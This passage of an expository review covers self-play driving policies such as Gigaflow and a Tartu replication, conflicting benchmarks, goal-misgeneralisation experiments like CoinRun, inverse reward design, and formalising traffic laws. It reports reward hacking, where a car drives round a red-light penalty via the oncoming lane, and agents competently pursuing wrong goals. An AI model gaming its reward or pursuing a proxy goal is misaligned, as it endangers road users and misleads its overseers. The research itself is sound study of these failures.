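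The figure of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of driving, comes from longer drives in Gigaflow itself. An incident is a collision or a departure from the road. For comparison, the team cites an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 vehicle kilometres. But the simulated traffic consisted of 50 copies of the policy, all weighted to put safety first, so the figure shows that careful copies of one driver almost never hit each other. The team had also removed the random variation in vehicle response and traffic lights, made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were, and let the policy choose an action 15 times a second instead of about three.

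### Benchmarks that disagree about good driving

A high score on one benchmark can require behaviour that lowers the score on another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score doesn't penalise running red lights, but it strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so running a light can raise it.

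The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores policies on another standard, realism, meaning how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. To get the best possible score, a simulated driver would have to leave the road wherever the recorded driver did. Gigaflow scored 0.62, while a policy that never moved scored 0.50.

A developer who tunes a policy to one benchmark therefore adopts the values built into that benchmark's scoring. The Gigaflow policy did well on all three driving scores, which is some evidence that it had not been tuned to a single set of rules. But the nuPlan score doesn't measure whether a car obeys traffic lights.

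### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues (August 2026) followed the Gigaflow approach with smaller networks and the map of a real city. They trained two network designs, Deep Sets and a Transformer, each with about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. The Tartu map has 436 km of lanes, compared with 136 km across Gigaflow's eight original maps. The results on CARLA's test routes and Waymax were:

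| Measure | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Share of route completed | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Infraction multiplier (1 is best) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Rate of vehicle collisions | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Rate of red-light violations | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| Rate of stop-sign violations | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Waymax score | 99.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
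| Driving experience in training | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |

The CARLA score is route completion multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The Transformer scored 29 mainly because it broke traffic rules. It hit other vehicles less often than Gigaflow did on these routes, and the team considers the two broadly similar on collisions across three sets of CARLA routes. On Waymax, which scores only progress, collisions and leaving the road, the Transformer is less than three points behind Gigaflow. How well the approach appears to work therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

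The team attributes about 84% of the 110 red-light violations it inspected to CARLA's stricter definition of the offence, and the other 16% to reward hacking in the oncoming lane. It attributes the stop-sign violations to the missing reward.

Gigaflow's results complicate these explanations. Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow modelled red lights in much the same way, yet it committed very few violations. They also note that the Gigaflow paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed list includes a penalty only for crossing a line at a red light. If Gigaflow had no stop-sign penalty either, the missing reward cannot fully explain the difference.

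Tests on the Tartu map, where the roads were familiar, give better evidence about the objective. The team set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the team hid the stop line from both vehicles, the result changed in only one case. The policy had learned to avoid the other car, but apparently not to account for who had priority.

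The car was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. But the car chose the correct lane for a turn in 127 of 128 scenarios, so some conventions emerged without a reward for them.

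### Traffic that behaves differently

The May 2026 benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests directly whether self-play policies depend on familiar neighbours. Its researchers selected 1,000 difficult scenes from the Waymo dataset and changed only the software that controlled the surrounding vehicles. One policy had trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. The table compares its at-fault collisions with those of the rule-based planner that follows its lane:

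| Surrounding vehicles | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive setting | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Conditioned policy, cautious setting | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (a car-following formula) | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART (a model that imitates human drivers) | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Recorded vehicles that do not react | 21.2% | 3.1% |

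The policy crashed more often among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. A policy trained only in assertive traffic can be unsafe around drivers who hesitate.

Recorded vehicles are an unfair test in one respect, because they cannot brake for a car that gets in their way. The rule-based planner crashed about three times as often among them as among the self-play vehicles, while the self-play policy crashed more than forty times as often. The planner had a low crash rate but often failed to reach its goal. It reached its goal in 35% of the scenes with aggressive vehicles and in less than a third of the scenes with any other type, while the self-play policy reached its goal in 64% to 97%.

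The researchers then trained a second policy with a more complex reward, which included terms for comfort and lane position. Nearly all the reward weights matched those Gigaflow used in its 17.5-year test, but they stayed fixed during training. This policy also crashed rarely among self-play traffic and more often among vehicles using the Intelligent Driver Model. The paper plots the crash rates without listing them and describes the gap as wider than under the simple reward. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not solve the problem either.

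This result doesn't contradict Gigaflow, because neither policy trained with random weights. It suggests that Gigaflow's robustness came from the variety among its drivers more than from the list of reward terms. The evidence for that is indirect, since the two projects also differ in maps, networks and amount of training. The benchmark results have no error bars, and the benchmark doesn't include traffic lights or stop signs.

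A hybrid planner did better in nearly every setting. It uses the rule-based planner by default and the self-play policy only when the car would crash, leave the road or make no progress under every rule-based option. When driving among recorded vehicles, it still caused a collision in 14.6% of the difficult scenes.

### Half an hour of human driving

Human data offers another way to make a policy fit in with other drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their policy a very simple reward: 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a separate network, the anchor, to imitate a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained the driving policy by self-play while minimising

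L = L<sub>RL</sub> + λ · E[D<sub>KL</sub>(anchor ‖ policy)]

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The second, weighted by λ, measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the anchor's in the situations the policy encounters. The loss therefore increases when the policy assigns low probability to actions that the anchor rates as likely, even if those actions earn no extra reward.

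The team tested each policy on 10,000 unseen scenes with recorded traffic:

| Human data | At-fault collisions | Off road | Goal reached without any collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but departures from the road more than doubled. The overall success rate hardly changed. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 and did not improve further with more data.

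The remaining collisions were also less severe. The team found that 23.3% of collisions under plain self-play, or about 50, involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour. With the anchor, the figure was 2.0%, or one collision.

The anchor also corrected a side effect of the objective. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the plain self-play policy hurried, finishing an average scene in 3.8 seconds. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions, without anyone having to write a reward for patience. Anchoring could help in Tartu, where Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

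Copying people more closely does not always make a car safer. A version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset scored higher on realism, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues took their human data and test scenes from the same dataset, so the study does not show whether half an hour of human driving data from one country would help in another.

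### Objective, simulator or scale

Giving way at random beside a stop line is a failure of the objective, because it happens on the training map and the training reward would not penalise it. Using the oncoming lane to drive round a red stop line is also a failure of the objective. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising a car for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane it uses.

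Other failures come from what the simulator left out. The Tartu cars sometimes hit light poles because the team had removed poles from the policy's observations, since CARLA describes them with boxes that extend over the lane. Some cars got stuck when they pulled out to pass and met an oncoming vehicle, because both braked and neither gave way. All the moving vehicles the policy met in training had been copies of itself, and the team concludes that it relied too heavily on others to cooperate.

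Small changes to the training simulator can greatly affect how well a policy drives in another simulator. The Tartu team varied each vehicle's steering and acceleration response by up to 10% in either direction, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Policies trained with the same reward but without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the controls respond differently.

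The best evidence about scale comes from Gigaflow's training, in which the reward and simulator stayed the same. In one test, several motorway lanes had to merge into one. After 10 billion steps, or about 95 years of driving, cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to merge. After 100 billion steps, every car merged reliably. The Tartu Transformer was trained on only 57 years of driving, so some of its clumsiness may come from too little training.

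Scale is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the gap. In the Tartu team's early experiments, larger networks made little difference, and the Transformer collided less than Deep Sets despite having a tenth of the experience. More training also gives a policy no incentive to obey a sign that its reward doesn't account for. The team did not repeat its training at Gigaflow's scale, so it is not yet known how much of the difference between 29 and 93 that would remove. A policy might also have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and distinguishing that from poor skill requires experiments designed to do so.

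### The changes these tests cover

The studies cover new maps, new kinds of simulated traffic and new ways of scoring. Gigaflow is good evidence that one policy can handle all three if its training was varied enough.

These results provide much less evidence about a change in the law. The closest case is Singapore, where traffic keeps left, but Gigaflow was trained on mirrored maps and had probably driven on both sides of the road. CARLA's stricter definition of a red-light offence was in effect a small rule change, and the Tartu policy kept driving by the old definition. Reward conditioning lets an operator raise or lower a weight that existed in training, but not add a rule that had no term in the reward.

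In every test, the car had to reach a given point safely. None of the studies changed the purpose of the trip, for example by having the car carry a patient or clear the way for an ambulance.

All the driving was simulated. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, although the nuPlan and Waymax recordings contain some real sensor errors, including missing traffic lights and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The Tartu policy assumes perfect detection, and its developers say it still collides and leaves the road too often for real traffic. They plan to train it with hidden objects and faulty detections before it drives in the city.

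## Experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal in new settings

The Tartu and Gigaflow tests changed the roads, the traffic and the scoring together, so they cannot show whether a policy learned the wrong goal or drove badly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simple video games to separate these two failures. They trained agents on a correct reward, then changed one feature of the game and observed how the agents used their skills. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2022, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

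### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

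In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between running right and jumping right still collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Better dodging could explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one recording, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

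Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it a little less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

In CoinRun, agents missed the coin far less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, and more random levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A maze experiment needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

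### Why a correct reward did not settle the goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct in every level, including those where the coin was moved. But when the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent gets the same reward whether its goal is to reach the coin or to reach the end. Which goal it learns then depends on which is easier for the network and algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a goal that uses simpler features or is rewarded more often along the way.

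Their keys-and-chests game is an example of the second kind. The agent scores only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the team changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

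Even "reach the end" was too simple a description of the agent's goal. The training method uses two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. The team then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, away from the position with the highest estimated reward.

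Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compare two explanations of an agent's recorded path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule that turns what it observes into a move. If the first explanation fits better and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised. On a small grid with scripted paths, the method gave goal-seeking a probability of 0.9999 when the path led to the target's old position and 0.07 when the path mostly wandered. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

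### Training on the levels with the most regret

Two per cent of random coins is easy to arrange for someone who already knows that the position of the coin is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a training method that finds the telling levels without that knowledge. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it fails to collect:

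G(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, and the coin is out of place in 1% of levels. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training can produce it. This illustrates the paper's first theorem, that training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the right goal are no more common than the training tolerance.

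Suppose a second program chooses the levels to make the regret as large as possible. For the policy that runs to the end, it picks only levels with a moved coin, and the regret can rise to 1. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The second theorem is that any policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 under every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well, because it would send the agent to unsolvable levels, which have no regret.

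The experiments used three small grid games. With levels drawn at random, agents needed this share of telling levels to learn the intended goal:

| Game | Intended goal | Goal that training also rewards | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

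So the 2% figure from CoinRun does not hold generally. In the first game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, and some methods worked with fewer. The strongest method also edits high-regret levels to make similar new ones. When an exact solver supplied the best possible score for each level, this method learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

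No exact solver exists for driving, so the method estimates the best possible score from the highest score any run has achieved so far. In keys and chests, this estimate made the level-editing method worse than random sampling. If an agent has never played a level well, the highest score for that level is low, so its regret looks small and the program skips it. The methods also could not help when training contained no levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, unless the edits could create some.

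Suppose a car has learned to wait for crossing traffic instead of the red light. The program could correct this only if it could generate a red light at an empty junction, and it would then presumably concentrate on that scene. But the reward must also be right in that scene. In the Tartu simulator, a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the stop line, so a program that searches for lost reward would count waiting at the light as the mistake.

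The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Of these, 96 were trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects and recorded which it reached first. Although the reward had never covered these choices, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back for testing. Agents remained attracted to features of the first object after the second round of training. When both objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents learned much less about the second object's new features. Retraining on a new objective may therefore leave part of the old one in place.

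Brown and Young also found that shape generally guided their agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Predicting which accidental feature an agent will learn to follow is harder than making sure that no feature always accompanies the goal.

### From mazes to cars, robots and language models

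In a toy world, a researcher can move one object and keep everything else the same, which leaves little doubt about why the behaviour changed. Such experiments are enough to refute the idea that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal, but they don't show how often the problem occurs on roads. Real traffic breaks up accidental patterns that a game would leave intact, but it also contains many more such patterns. Four years after the conference paper, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still used the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

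Driving research has found a related problem called shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) examines cars in the CARLA simulator that learned by imitating an expert and received points along their route as an input. When the cars drifted into unfamiliar positions, they steered straight for the nearest point. This helped them recover if the point was close, but could cause catastrophic steering errors if it was far away. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports a planner whose errors rose sharply when the researchers removed or distorted its speed reading. This is weaker evidence of shortcut learning, since a careful human would also drive worse without knowing the car's speed.

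These cars learned by copying recorded driving, without a reward, so they could not have learned the wrong goal from one. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) included policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. They searched the networks' internal signals for predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. Policies with good overall scores often had no timely prediction just before a near-collision, and correcting the mistaken predictions led to safer planned paths. The fault was in the policies' skill rather than their goal. None of these studies shows a car that trained on a correct reward and then competently pursued something else, though standard driving scores would not necessarily reveal one. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) similarly argues that scores for newer driving systems built on language models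 do not show whether the systems reason about causes or rely on shortcuts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different collections with different scenes, and the policies responded to the scene rather than the instruction. The team then reproduced the fault on a real robot. They trained it on one task filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B. When they told it to do the second task with the camera at position A, it did the first.

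More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. The three policies had trained on a dataset with over a million recorded episodes. Xing and colleagues derive how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera position, reveals the task when the data comes from two collections that share neither positions nor tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of tasks and camera positions within each collection. With one task and one position per collection, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common positions in each, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. It reaches zero only if the collections overlap, for instance by filming the same task from both positions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation.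 Changes to the training method can help as well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained robot policies to predict features of the future that do not depend on the look of the scene. The policies succeeded in 69.1% of tests with altered visuals, 11.4 points more than the best alternative, which still leaves nearly a third of attempts failing.

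For language models, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test by Shah and colleagues in which the model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher asked a question even when there were no unknown variables. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in small grid worlds. The agent always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, but key-like objects with no use or reward also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If so, the result resembles the keys-and-chests experiment, but here the goal came from a prompt, and the reward that shaped the model had nothing to do with grid worlds.

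Methods for detecting when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal lag behind demonstrations that it can happen. One approach scores each step of a language model's reasoning, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it can catch an agent pursuing a wrong objective over a long task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralisation with a more recently discovered problem, which comes from faulty training data. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it behave badly in general.

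### The written reward as evidence

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in rare levels, but acknowledge that it may not be in practice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume the opposite. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests it in a world without lava and doesn't think to mention lava in the reward. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive straight in.

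In their method, the written reward is a clue to the true one, and the robot interprets it in light of the world the engineer had in mind. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, expressed as a list of weights on terrain and other features. Let φ be the features that a robot meets, on average, when it follows the written reward in the training world. The true score of that behaviour is the weighted sum w·φ. The likelihood is then

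P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

An engineer is more likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the world she tested. The number β expresses how good she is at it: at zero she writes rewards at random, and a large value means she rarely errs. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the robot has taken the written reward into account:

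P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before reading the reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written, so that a candidate does not become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly.

Suppose the engineer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. The dirt path is truly worth 2 points more if she dislikes grass, and the shorter route across the grass is truly worth 2 points more if she doesn't mind it. The robot starts with a 50% probability that she dislikes grass. When she writes the reward that leads along the dirt, that probability rises to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, with β = 1.

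The designer's reward function gives the robot no information about the value of lava. No route in the training world touches lava, so its weight is multiplied by zero in every term and drops out of the calculation. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to a lava square being worth −20 or +20, those probabilities remain unchanged.

The last step is to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and scores 6 before counting it, while the detour scores 2. On average the lava is worth nothing, so a robot that maximises the average takes the direct route. Averaging over the candidates is the same as planning with their mean, and it throws the uncertainty away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

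best route = argmax<sub>routes</sub> min<sub>w in sample</sub> w·φ(route)

The direct route could score −14 and the detour scores 2 whatever the lava is worth, so the robot goes round.

The experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. The cautious robot ended up in lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target. The cautious robot headed for a target where both readings matched. In a harder version, it received 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava, but still mostly avoided lava.

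### Priors, sensors and the robot that stays put

The robot can be uncertain only about things its sensors detect. In another version of Lavaland, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did much worse. When the classifier labels a lava square as a target, the robot has little reason to be careful with it.

The prior must also include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use weighted sums of features, as in their example of a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of those three numbers probably can't express "avoid lava". The researchers also assume that designers make independent, random errors. The audit of driving rewards found several groups making the same error, a crash penalty too small to outweigh progress. However, those designers had adjusted their rewards until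 the driving looked right, and the likelihood requires only good behaviour in the training world.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because Z(w) covers every reward the engineer might have written, and evaluating each one means solving a planning problem. The team tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as if it were β expert demonstrations, and infers goals from them with existing methods. Planning remained the bottleneck in both. A robot must also be able to plan with the candidate rewards, which the Gigaflow and Tartu policies do not do on the road.

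Caution can also bring a robot to a halt. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava because it might be terrible also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. How far this goes depends on the reference point the robot uses to compare worst cases. It needs one because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate reward function, a robot that is unsure about everything else stays where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this desirable when uncertainty is very high. That may be true on a lawn, but a car that stops in a motorway lane because it has never seen a burning lorry creates a new hazard. In their tests, the average features of the training behaviour worked better as a reference point, making the robot fall back on routes like those it knows. They suspect this did well because a familiar kind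 of route was usually still available.

Their main reply is that the robot should ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a way to choose these questions, though it still needs a prior and a workable approximation of the posterior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning and lists several ways to plan cautiously, including assuming the worst case for each position or for the whole route.

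Armstrong and colleagues tried a related idea on CoinRun, working from screen images. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned points in training: reaching the coin or reaching the end. The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, and an agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses collected it in 65.42%. When a person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and picked the right one, the figure rose by about six percentage points, to 71.70%. The researchers tested the method on one game, and their company owns it. The agent with the human answer also practised for a further 100,000 steps in the new levels, which a car that meets a burning lorry could not do.

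To ask for help, an agent must first notice that something has changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent has no internal sign that the coin has moved, so it may never ask for help if its requests depend on one.

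## Giving a system new rules after training

In 2024, Atlanta's city council voted 10–3 to ban right turns at red lights in three central districts from the start of 2026, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No right on red*. Most American cities allow the turn after a full stop if the way is clear. A driverless taxi that learned to drive under that rule would repeatedly break the ban, even though its streets, sensors and passengers had stayed the same. Its operator could retrain it with a new reward, edit a map or rule table, change the inputs of a reward-conditioned policy, or have a language model read the ordinance.

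The same ban on turning on red can require different data in different cities. WHDH's *Cambridge City Council votes to ban turns on red* reports that Cambridge, Massachusetts, chose a citywide ban, so one entry for the whole city is enough. A 2022 bill before Washington's council proposed prohibiting the turn except at designated intersections, which calls for a list of exceptions (Streetsblog USA's *Advocates Hope D.C.’s Proposed Right-On-Red Ban Will Inspire National Reform*). Atlanta's ban needs district boundaries, and the ordinance also requires clear markings at the affected intersections. Crews only began putting up the signs in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Slaps 'No Turn On Red' On Downtown Drivers* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. If so, a car that relied on signs would have kept turning for months after the ban began, while a car with the districts on its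 map would have waited, though the ban may not have legally applied at unmarked intersections.

### Four routes to the car

| Route | What it needs | How engineers can test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new reward | A penalty for the turn and an input that shows where the ban applies | The full set of release tests, because any behaviour may have changed | The car finds a loophole or keeps part of the old habit |
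| Editing a map or rule table | A planner or checking layer that uses the table | A check of each entry, then simulated trips through the affected junctions | An entry is wrong, missing or late |
| Changing a conditioned policy's inputs | A separate weight for this turn, varied during training | Test runs at every setting in use | The car turns less often but still turns |
| Having a language model read the ordinance | The current text and a way to turn the answer into driving | Comparison with answers from legal experts | The model misses the rule, misreads it or acts against it |

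Retraining may require only modest computing, since Gigaflow's policy took less than ten days on one machine. Testing probably takes more resources. A new penalty is also useless if the policy cannot observe where the ban applies, because the network will behave the same way at two junctions that look identical to it, even if their rewards differ. The maze agents that Brown and Young retrained on a second object remained attracted to features of the first.

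Editing rules in a map avoids most of these problems. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of roads on OpenStreetMap, covering nine robotaxi regions in the United States and China, and ran simulated traffic on the result. Each requirement is attached to a particular piece of road, so an engineer could change the rules at one junction without affecting the others. Each entry could also include the date its law takes effect.

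Developers can sometimes apply a new rule to a trained policy by editing its input. The Tartu policy's input shows a red light as a coloured line across the entry lane. If a similar policy had been trained without this line across right-turn lanes, and right turns on red were later banned, drawing the line there would probably make the car wait. The ban requires the same response to a red light that the policy already learned in other lanes. A duty with no counterpart in training would need a checking layer or a new reward.

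The conditioned policies described earlier have one weight for all red lights. Raising it on entering Midtown would adjust the car's behaviour at every red light there, but would not give it a new rule for right turns. A separate weight for right turns would solve that, but the designers would have to think of it before training. Even then, raising that weight would make illegal turns less likely without ruling them out. The Gigaflow and Tartu tests give no direct evidence of how well changing weights works as a way to add new rules.

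### Turning a traffic law into a formula

A rule table or checking layer needs the law in a form that software can evaluate. Many researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", and → means "if … then". In simplified form, the usual American rule on red lights could be written as

G((light is red ∧ car crosses the line) → (car turns right ∧ car has stopped ∧ way is clear))

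where ∧ means "and". Atlanta's ban adds one more condition after the arrow, "junction is outside the zone". That condition is easy to check on a map. The difficult one, "way is clear", was there already, which makes a ban easier to formalise than the permission it replaces.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, give a complete translation of a German rule. The country's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires a driver to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The translation begins by defining "large enough", using what amounts to the RSS formula without any acceleration during the reaction time:

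d<sub>safe</sub> = v²/(2b) − v<sub>lead</sub>²/(2b<sub>lead</sub>) + v·t

Here v and b are the car's speed and strongest braking rate, v<sub>lead</sub> and b<sub>lead</sub> are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. The next step is to define two statements that are either true or false at each moment. "Precedes" is true if the other vehicle is ahead of the car in its lane, and "keeps safe distance" is true if the gap is larger than d<sub>safe</sub>. The finished rule is

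G(precedes → keeps safe distance)

Lin and colleagues simplify one detail, a condition about whether the other vehicle has just cut in.

The required gap depends heavily on the reaction time t, which the regulation does not specify. At 20 metres per second, with braking rates of 6 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, the gap is 16 metres with the 0.4-second reaction time Lin and colleagues use, and 28 metres with a reaction time of one second. The rule also drops the word "generally", since G allows no exceptions.

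### Words that resist translation

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each German rule for dual carriageways into a premise and a conclusion, and added every exception to the premise. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and the team used the same figure for cars because it had no other. Some exceptions apply in dense traffic. The team found no official density that a machine could use, so it chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

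Other words in traffic rules depend on a driver's reasons. For example, drivers in Germany are not allowed to brake abruptly without reason. Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the car is carrying out its own emergency manoeuvre, so in their version of the rule, the designer of that manoeuvre decides what counts as a good reason.

Laws can also conflict. Where a lane ends, German law requires vehicles to merge alternately, but traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the regulation that makes one rule an exception to the other. A rulebook could rank the two rules, but the engineer would have to choose the ranking.

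In a simulated German street used by Lin and colleagues, a car was approaching a junction too fast to satisfy both the distance rule and the rule against abrupt braking. One of the actions the system evaluated, slowing down in the lane, would have avoided a collision, but no version of it satisfied both rules and the speed limit. The system fell back on an emergency stop.

### How often recorded drivers break the formulas

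Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China:

| Rule | German recording | Chinese recording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Broken about 8% of the time | Broken about 4% of the time |
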